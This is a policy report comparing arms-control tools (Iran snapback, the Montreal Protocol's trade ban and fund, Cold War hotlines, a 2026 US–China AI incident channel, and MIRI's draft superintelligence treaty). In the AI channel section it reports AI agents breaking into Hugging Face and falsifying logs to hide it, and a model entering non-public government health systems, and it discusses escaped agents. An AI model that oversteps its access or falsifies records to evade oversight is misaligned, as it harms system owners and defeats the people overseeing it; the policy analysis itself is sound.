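The restored measures include an arms embargo, a freeze on Iranian assets and limits on missile work. Snapback revived them without Russia's or China's consent, but administering them still requires ordinary Council decisions. The committee that oversees the sanctions did not meet in its first year because members could not agree on a chair, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a new mandate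 for the experts meant to monitor violations, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every state, but Russia and China do not recognise them.

### Whether they changed Iran's conduct

Iran's early compliance is weak evidence that the threat of snapback sanctions deterred it from cheating, because Iran was also receiving the trade and oil revenue it had bargained for. Its later breaches followed the US withdrawal, a political decision that no clause of the deal could prevent. Trump cited the expiry dates as a reason for leaving, but the main enrichment limits were still in force when he left. A treaty would have been harder for Obama to conclude, and Trump might still have left it, as the United States left the ABM Treaty.

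Snapback was a weaker threat after 2018 because American sanctions had already driven away most foreign banks and oil buyers, and that loss mattered more to Iran's economy than the UN measures did. Iran also broke the limits gradually, so the Europeans never faced a single breach that clearly justified ending the whole deal. They waited six years and acted only when the procedure was about to expire, so the expiry date explains the timing of the snapback better than any particular breach does.

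The Cairo agreement is the best sign that the threat had some influence, because Iran signed it during the 30-day countdown. But inspectors did not return to the bombed enrichment plants, and Iran abandoned the agreement after the sanctions came back. The war also makes this evidence hard to interpret. Iran's foreign minister said that the United States had attacked "right in the middle of negotiations" and that Iran had no reason to trust it, according to the United Nations' *UN / Iran Sanctions Vote*. Smaller automatic penalties that ended when Iran corrected a breach would have given the Europeans a usable response in 2019, when Iran was only slightly over the limits and inspectors could still measure by how much.

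## The Montreal Protocol: trade limits, payments and rules that can be tightened

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Twenty-four countries negotiated the protocol in 1987, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The parties have tightened its limits many times since then, whereas the limits in the Iran deal were due to expire one after another.

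CFCs were very useful and very dangerous, though nobody wanted them as weapons. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans, insulating foam and asthma inhalers. They barely react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

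A country that gave up CFCs on its own would have paid the whole cost and shared the benefit with everyone else. Most environmental treaties have handled this kind of problem poorly, and the Montreal Protocol is the usual example of one that worked.

### Closing the market to outsiders

The protocol caps each party's production of CFCs and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. With a cap on production alone, a rich country could have closed its plants and bought from abroad. The negotiators also worried about leakage, in which production moves to countries outside the treaty and cancels the members' cuts.

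Article 4 deals with this danger. According to the current text, published by the UN Environment Programme as *Article 4*, parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in January 1993. They also had to list products that contain CFCs and stop importing those from non-parties. They agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and to give no new subsidies for those exports.

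The original 1987 version was milder on exports from rich countries. Under its wording, printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption after 1992. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-party would have had to count all 100 against its own cap.

The parties also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but don't contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that experts found this was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can't easily tell which solvent was used to clean a circuit board.

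A non-party can keep trading despite the ban if it obeys the protocol's limits and submits data to prove it. A state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it has joined the rest of the protocol.

### How a trade ban can change the incentives

Barrett argues that the ban gave countries a strong reason to join. An invented example shows how, using the structure of a later model of his summarised in lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

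Suppose eleven countries must each decide whether to join. Joining costs a country 6, because it has to replace its CFCs, and its cut in CFC use is worth 1 to every country, including itself. Under a trade ban, each member loses 2 for every country outside, and each outsider loses 2 for every member. The table shows what one country gets, depending on how many of the other ten have joined.

| Others that have joined | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | Ban: join | Ban: stay out |
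|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | −7 | −6 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | −4 | −7 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | −10 |

For example, if seven other countries have joined and members ban trade with non-members, a country that joins gains 8 in benefits but loses 6 from replacing CFCs and 6 in trade with the three outsiders, for a net of −4. If it stays out, it gains 7 in benefits but loses 14 in trade with the seven members, for a net of −7.

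Without the ban, a country always does better by 5 if it stays out, so nobody joins and everyone gets 0, although everyone would get 5 if all eleven joined. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the ban, a country still does better by staying out if six or fewer others have joined, but once seven have joined, each remaining country does better by joining too. When all eleven are members, nobody loses any trade. *Earth stewardship* describes this as a change from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination problem, in which each country is willing to act if enough others do.

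However, the ban makes it harder to get started, because the first country to join would lose 25 instead of 5. Everyone staying out therefore remains a stable outcome. For this reason, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) calls linking trade to a shared benefit a coordination game "at best". The protocol's entry-into-force threshold reduced the risk for early members, because the treaty bound nobody until enough large consumers had ratified.

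Members also have to be willing to carry out the threat of a trade ban, even though they would lose trade too. Barrett argues that they had their own reason to impose the ban because it protected them from leakage. He warns that harsher penalties tend to be less credible.

He also writes that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. This may be too strong, because the text required parties to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty in 1990, and China joined only in 1991, according to the State Council of China. But the ban clearly mattered to countries that depended on exports. South Korea, which sold refrigerators and air-conditioned cars abroad, joined in 1992, and its manufacturers had an obvious interest in keeping those markets.

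### Paying for poorer countries to change

China and India wanted help as well as access to markets. They expected demand for refrigerators to grow enormously, and rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of complying. Rich parties contribute according to the scale that the UN uses to divide its own budget. By July 2007 they had paid in $2.27 billion, according to Barrett.

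The fund covers only the extra cost of avoiding the controlled chemicals. If a company planned to spend $3 million on a foam production line and a CFC-free line costs $3.4 million, the fund can pay the additional $400,000. It can also compensate producers for closing plants. In 1999 the fund's executive committee, where rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats, agreed to pay China $150 million to shut its CFC plants in stages.

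In the invented example, if the fund paid a country's full cost of 6, the country would join even without a trade ban, because it would gain 1 from its own cut. Other countries would have to provide that 6. Under the actual protocol, rich countries were willing to pay such costs because growth in Chinese and Indian consumption could have cancelled their own cuts.

Developing countries also had about ten more years to meet the CFC limits, but had to reach the same end point. Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, which set no limits on developing countries' greenhouse gas emissions. In 2018 a Chinese vice-minister said that China had phased out 280,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, half of the developing countries' total (Hou, 2018, *China phases out 280,000 metric tons of ozone-depleting substances*).

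China joined a year after the parties agreed on the fund, when the import ban was already in effect, so it is unclear from the dates alone whether the fund or the ban mattered more. The money probably mattered more to countries that exported few products containing CFCs.

### Tightening a limit without a new treaty

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can change the limits on chemicals it already controls through a procedure called adjustment, which is faster than amendment. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The parties then try to agree on new limits by consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided the decision has majorities among both the developed and the developing countries. The decision normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notification.

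| Decision | CFC limit for developed countries |
|---|---|
| Original protocol, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 |

The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen adjustments became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting. A party cannot opt out of an adjustment, though it can opt out of a new annex to the Kyoto Protocol. A party that rejects a new limit has to leave the Montreal Protocol, and the trade ban then applies to it.

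The parties still need an amendment to add a new family of chemicals. In 1997 they used both procedures at the same meeting, as documents from the University of Oregon show. They adopted the adjustment by a decision, but the amendment had to wait for enough ratifications. Amendments have added articles to the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) on methyl bromide, a pesticide, and on two groups of chemicals that replaced CFCs. The parties added one of these groups, the hydrofluorocarbons, in 2016 because it warms the climate, although it does not harm ozone.

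Being able to adjust the limits was useful because nobody in 1987 knew how quickly companies could replace CFCs. The first limit was modest enough for governments to accept and gave companies a reason to develop substitutes. As substitutes became available, the parties could tighten the limit without asking every legislature to approve the change. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times, according to Barrett.

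### The record

Every UN member has joined the protocol, and reported production of CFCs for most uses had ended by 2010. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that emissions of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, fell from about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 54,000 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2012. Much of the remaining emissions leaked from old foam and equipment.

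The ozone layer is recovering more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The 2022 scientific assessment, published by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, found continued recovery in the upper stratosphere outside the polar regions but no sign of it in the lower stratosphere.

Some of the fall in production would have happened without the treaty. The United States had already banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the benefits of acting outweighed the costs for most countries, and were large enough to justify some influential states acting alone. The treaty's effect is easier to see in developing countries, where consumption was set to grow and the fund paid factories to switch away from CFCs.

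### How scientists found the hidden CFC-11

The protocol relies heavily on governments' own figures for production and trade. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues showed that the figures for CFC-11 could not be complete.

The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but the decline then slowed by about half. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50 per cent. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so this pointed to a new source in the north. After 2012, CFC-11 levels in autumn air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of other industrial chemicals, and wind records linked the more polluted samples to eastern Asia.

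The researchers estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of that rise. They also considered whether old foam might be releasing more CFC-11, for example when builders demolished insulated buildings. This would explain the measurements only if the share of stored CFC-11 that escaped each year had doubled in 15 years, which they thought improbable. They concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11.

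Stations closer to the source helped locate the emissions. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how winds carry pollution. It found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

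Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, looked for the users of CFC-11. *Blowing It* (EIA, 2018) presented evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that used the chemical to make insulating foam. Producers and traders told EIA researchers posing as buyers that CFC-11 was cheaper and made better foam than the alternatives.

China disputed the scale of the problem. Officials said a national campaign had found no large-scale use of CFC-11 in foam (Hou 2019, *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*). China Daily, a state newspaper, reported 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, in which the authorities seized 84 tonnes, less than one per cent of the estimated global increase in emissions in a single year.

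The government nevertheless tightened enforcement. It trained 370 local officers, and chemical companies set up a hotline and rewards for informants, according to a Chinese report that UNEP published. The government also installed online monitors at plants that make carbon tetrachloride, the main ingredient of CFC-11. Monitoring these plants made sense because there were only 16 of them, far fewer than the foam factories.

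Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in 2019, returning to their level before the increase, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). Publicity and enforcement probably helped, but they may not fully explain the drop. Manufacturers usually make CFC-12 along with CFC-11, and CFC-12 emissions from eastern China had already dropped sharply around 2016. Illegal production may therefore have begun to decline before the scientists published their findings. CFC-11 emissions would have taken longer to fall, because foam releases the gas gradually.

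The parties did not penalise China. They reminded governments of their reporting duties and asked their experts how to fill gaps in atmospheric monitoring, according to UNEP. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that unreported production added 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes of emissions by 2019. They expect this to delay the ozone layer's global recovery by five to sixteen months, although foam that still contains illegal CFC-11 could lengthen the delay.

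The 2022 assessment could not determine whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped. The protocol still allows companies to make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals if they use them up in the process. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* finds signs that unreported production linked to this permitted industry is growing.

### Would the same clauses work for weapons?

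The negotiators in Montreal had several advantages. Affordable substitutes were within reach, and a fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. Barrett points out that these companies were also the best placed to sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed. Cheating also gave no state military power, so a foam factory that saved money by using illegal CFC-11 gave no other government a reason to break the treaty in self-defence.

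Detection was easier too. CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the world, so scientists can measure its global concentration without any government's permission. A centrifuge plant or a secret laboratory leaves no comparable trace. Even so, the first published warning came five years after emissions rose, which is long enough for a capable state to build a nuclear bomb.

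The trade ban depended heavily on these conditions. In the invented example, the last country outside gains 15 by joining. If staying out also brought a military advantage worth 20, it would remain outside despite losing all its trade with the members. The temptation to stay out may grow as membership grows, since a weapon is worth most to a government when its rivals have given theirs up. The mild trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention have not persuaded Israel to join. A much broader ban would hurt countries outside more, but it would also hurt members more, which makes it less credible.

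The fund depended on affordable substitutes. Its committee could compare the price of two production lines and pay the difference, but there is no substitute for a nuclear deterrent that a fund could buy. Payments are more useful when a government wants to give up a weapon but cannot afford to dismantle it. In the 1990s, for example, the United States helped pay to dismantle Soviet missiles.

Adjustment depends less on cheap substitutes or the number of producers, but it requires parties to let a majority bind them. Governments accepted this for industrial chemicals, where the stakes were mostly commercial and where rich and poor countries could each block a decision as a group. A nuclear power would probably not let other states vote on the size of its arsenal. It might accept the procedure for a technical list or an inspection threshold, much as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention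 agreed to add Novichok agents to a schedule.

The procedure also works best when the thing being limited can be measured. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* stresses that the protocol's commitments were binding, dated and measurable. Parties add up the tonnes of each chemical, weighted by the damage it does to ozone, and can lower the permitted total at their next meeting. Such a rule would suit centrifuges and stocks of enriched uranium, but nobody has a comparable unit for measuring cyberweapons.

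## Hotlines and incident notices, from 1963 to the US–China channel on AI

Governments that cannot agree to limit a dangerous technology, or have no way to measure it, can still agree to warn each other about it. Since 1963 the nuclear powers have opened direct lines, promised notice of accidents and missile launches, and set rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. These agreements, which do not remove any weapons, are meant to stop one government from mistaking another's accident or test for an attack.

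### What Washington and Moscow agreed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) reports that the Soviet ambassador recalled handing telegrams to a messenger and praying that he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It carried typed messages, which gave each side time to translate and think before replying. Operators tested the line every hour.

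The hotline between Washington and Moscow could correct a misunderstanding, but it could not stop a government from carrying out a decision. Its first serious use was in the Six-Day War of 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft toward it. Soviet commanders could have concluded that the Americans were joining the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. In 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Soviet troops stayed there for nine years.

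Under the 1971 accidents agreement, each side must immediately report any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of nuclear war. It must do the same when its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects. Neither country has had an accidental nuclear explosion, so the main duty remains untested. In November 1979, an American warning centre mistook a training program for a Soviet missile attack. The news leaked to the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter to complain. A government may prefer to keep quiet about an embarrassing mistake even when it has a formal duty to report it.

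The 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement bans mock attacks on the other side's ships, tells shadowing ships to keep clear, and gives crews a set of signals. It also requires several days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from both navies met every year to review recent incidents.

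Serious incidents became less common over the following decade, although relations had also improved for other reasons by the time the two sides signed. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about the right of passage. The agreement set rules for how crews should sail safely near each other but did not settle that dispute.

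The 1988 launch-notice agreement requires at least 24 hours' warning of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the launch and impact areas. Offices in both capitals, staffed day and night, handle the notices. Russia said it would keep sending them after it suspended New START in 2023. In November 2024 it warned Washington about half an hour before firing a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, though the agreement did not cover such missiles. This is good evidence that a warning system can survive a war in which the two governments support opposite sides.

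A notice also has to reach the people watching the radar. Norway told the Russian government weeks in advance about the launch of a research rocket in January 1995, but Russian radar operators took the rocket for a possible American missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

Ruhl cautions that most crisis messages are classified and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline. Governments have used these agreements, and in cases like the *Liberty* it is easy to see how a message helped, but the record does not show that any of the agreements prevented a war.

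### The calls that China did not answer

The United States and China opened a line between their leaders in 1998 and a defence line in 2008. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the AI policy institute IAPS, gives a discouraging history of both. Calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China did not use the defence line during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

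Elmgren and Koh note that the defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which makes it useless in a fast crisis. The Moscow line has no such requirement, but this difference does not explain why nobody answered the leaders' line.

Politics explains more of China's silence. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks to show its displeasure. Moscow was often as angry with Washington, but after the Cuban missile crisis both governments believed that a misunderstanding could destroy them within the hour. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have expected a nuclear war in 1999 or 2001, so China risked little by staying silent.

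The United States and China also had fewer shared interests at sea than the United States and the Soviet Union had. American and Soviet ships harassed each other, so both navies gained from rules. American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast far more than Chinese ones patrol near America's, and Chinese officials have argued that safety rules would make those patrols easier. From Beijing's point of view, the Americans would get most of the benefit.

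China has accepted some contacts. Ruhl writes that General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, reportedly used the defence line in 2020 to assure his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning a surprise attack. China had a strong reason to listen because its military feared such an attack. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren cite the two countries' maritime military talks as evidence that they can sustain a dialogue if it is regular, narrow and beneficial to both sides.

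### The AI channel of September 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this narrow commitment in their written accounts of the meeting. The Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University with laying the groundwork for the agreement.

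Under President Trump, the focus of the talks shifted toward accidents. In New York on 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI as part of their trade negotiations. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The state news agency Xinhua's report, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention an alert system.

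Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington that week. The White House fact sheet announced a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The difference in names could matter if an incident involves an ordinary AI system, because one side might say the channel is only for the most advanced ones.

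Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The 1971 accidents agreement at least specified which events required a notice and which line would carry it.

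The White House has also ruled out some ways of developing the arrangement. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He might object even to a duty to send alerts combined with a body to settle disputes about them.

### Which incidents should count?

Analysts expect very different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told the US government broadcaster Voice of America that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

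Elmgren and Koh would cover sudden events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They would exclude problems that develop slowly, and would leave to other channels any attack that one state attributes to the other.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that some events should trigger an alert before anyone has confirmed harm. These include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control. A developer may know that somebody has stolen its model but never see what the thief does with it. World Health Organization rules similarly require governments to report smallpox from the first case.

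The four proposals give different answers for some invented incidents.

| Proposed threshold | Escaped agent enters the other country's health database but takes nothing | Criminals steal a powerful model's weights, with no harm yet | Escaped agent shuts down a hospital in the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Notice | No notice | Notice |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | No notice | No notice | Notice |
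| Elmgren and Koh: danger needing an urgent, large-scale response | No notice | Probably a notice | Notice |
| Gomez and colleagues: listed events, even without harm | Notice | Notice | Notice |

The first column resembles a real case. OpenAI said that during an exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, and that the company had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Under Chan's threshold, a similar entry into a Chinese system would not require a call to Beijing. But Chinese officials who discovered the intrusion themselves might well suspect the US government.

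A low threshold also has drawbacks, since officials might start to ignore alerts if every unauthorised login produced one. Gomez and colleagues tested their full set of eight criteria on ten incidents, escalating five, giving two a lesser alert and discarding three. They discarded one case, which involved military AI targeting, because the framework accepts existing legal exclusions for military systems. A US–China channel with the same exclusions would not cover accidents between armed forces, which were the main concern of the Cold War agreements.

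Whatever the threshold, each government first has to learn what happened at its own companies. Triolo says both countries would need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Suppose an American AI agent disables a Chinese power station, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington would report 80 per cent of accidents in time and falsely claim an accident after 20 per cent of attacks, a notice should raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 80 per cent. But if poor reporting by companies meant that Washington could give notice of only 20 per cent of accidents, and its rate of false claims stayed the same, a notice should leave Beijing's estimate at 50 per cent.

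Someone must also be able to understand the alert. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical agencies: the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and China's foreign ministry with the country's internet regulator. They prefer civilian hosts because governments often cut military contacts first. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process".

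Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent meetings between technical experts, with no bargaining over concessions. This is probably the best place to start. The hourly hotline tests and yearly naval meetings gave American and Soviet officials practice before they needed it, and if officials use a line every week, someone is more likely to notice when a message goes unanswered.

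### Shenzhen, November 2026

Before leaving for China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under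 human control but does not mention military decisions.

Even if both leaders said exactly what Bessent reported, the understanding is vague. A human could be "involved" by approving each strike, or by switching on a system that then picks its own targets. Nobody has said which actions are "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, by contrast, named one decision that had to stay with humans. Neither commitment includes any means of verification, and a government would find it very hard to see how another's command system works.

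Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for it. The Global Times and KJZZ accounts describe the leaders' own discussions and mention neither a separate session nor a working channel. It is therefore too early to say whether anyone would answer an alert.

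### When the accident is in a laboratory

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986 may be the closest precedent for an accident inside one country that endangers others. The Soviet government did not publicly announce the explosion until two days later, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to report nuclear accidents that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. Early notice lets neighbours protect their people and food, but it does not make the reactor safer.

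An AI alert could help in the same way. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory, Chinese operators who had been warned could look for it and fix the weaknesses it exploits. An early explanation could also persuade Beijing not to retaliate.

Unlike radioactive fallout, which can reveal an accident that a government wants to hide, an intrusion by an AI agent may not show who built the agent. Even the developer may not realize at first that its agent was responsible. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. During a similar week-long delay, the US government could not have sent China a reliable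 notice of an attack unless it had found the source itself.

A government that knows a model has escaped may still not tell a rival, because doing so would reveal what the model can do and how badly its developer guarded it. This is the disclosure problem again, and governments face no penalty for staying silent when the channel is voluntary.

Ruhl suggests going further and giving notice of major training runs, as the 1971 agreement requires for some missile launches. Such notice could make a rival's progress less surprising, but it could also encourage the side receiving it to speed up. A test missile comes down within an hour in an area announced in advance, whereas a training run can last for months, and its developers may not know how dangerous the model is until they have finished and tested it.

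No form of notice gives the other government a say in whether a training run goes ahead. If a laboratory is about to build a system that nobody can control, a call to Beijing might give China time to prepare, but it would not stop the laboratory. Stopping it would require domestic law or a treaty that limits AI development itself.

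## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, clause by clause

The US–China channel lets either government warn the other about a dangerous AI system but gives neither the power to stop it. In November 2025, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft treaty that would provide that power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles and a commentary explaining the drafting choices. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

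They assume that companies may soon build such a system without knowing how to make it pursue goals people would accept, a problem known as alignment. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can interpret those numbers well enough to predict what the model will do. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies a halt, possibly for decades.

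Many people who work on AI reject this premise. Some doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence, and others expect companies to solve alignment as they go, perhaps with AI doing much of the research. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that focusing on superintelligence may mean neglecting the nearer danger of AI in weapons and military command. Readers who reject the premise will think the draft far too burdensome, but they can still ask whether its clauses would work.

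### Two governments in charge

Scher and colleagues took most of their clauses from earlier treaties and laws. They acknowledge that a clause with a precedent may still fail, because the precedent shows only that governments can adopt such a clause. In the table, a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and an H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

| Clause | What it would do | Main precedent cited |
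|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Give the United States and China joint control | The IAEA's Board of Governors |
| Training limits | Ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22 | The 1974 cap on the size of underground nuclear tests |
| Declared sites | Put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring | START I's lists of weapons sites |
| Chip production | Track new chips from the factory onward | The INF Treaty's factory monitoring |
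| Research | Restrict work on more efficient AI and chips | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| Protective actions | Allow sabotage or force as a last resort | Sanctions and strikes on Iran and Iraq |
| Staged start | Begin with declarations and shared information | The gradual growth of earlier arms control |

The council would at first have only two members and could act only if both agreed. Each could also veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates inspections and sets detailed rules. The council is more like the joint commissions of the American–Soviet treaties, which could not settle a dispute when one side refused to give way, than the IAEA's board, which has 35 members and can outvote any of them.

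The consensus rule weakens the challenge inspection clause more than any other. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But both council members must first approve the inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled this clause on the chemical convention, but they reversed its most important feature, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

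*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by letting a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, along with ten elected states. However, the United States and China would be less willing to join a body that could outvote them both. A simpler fix would be to keep the two-member council but bar the accused state from voting on an inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

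### How much training would be legal

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP have no oversight.

A common rule of thumb estimates the size of a run:

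training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to work out how to improve the prediction.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Ban |
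| 8 billion | 2 trillion | 9.6 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | No oversight |

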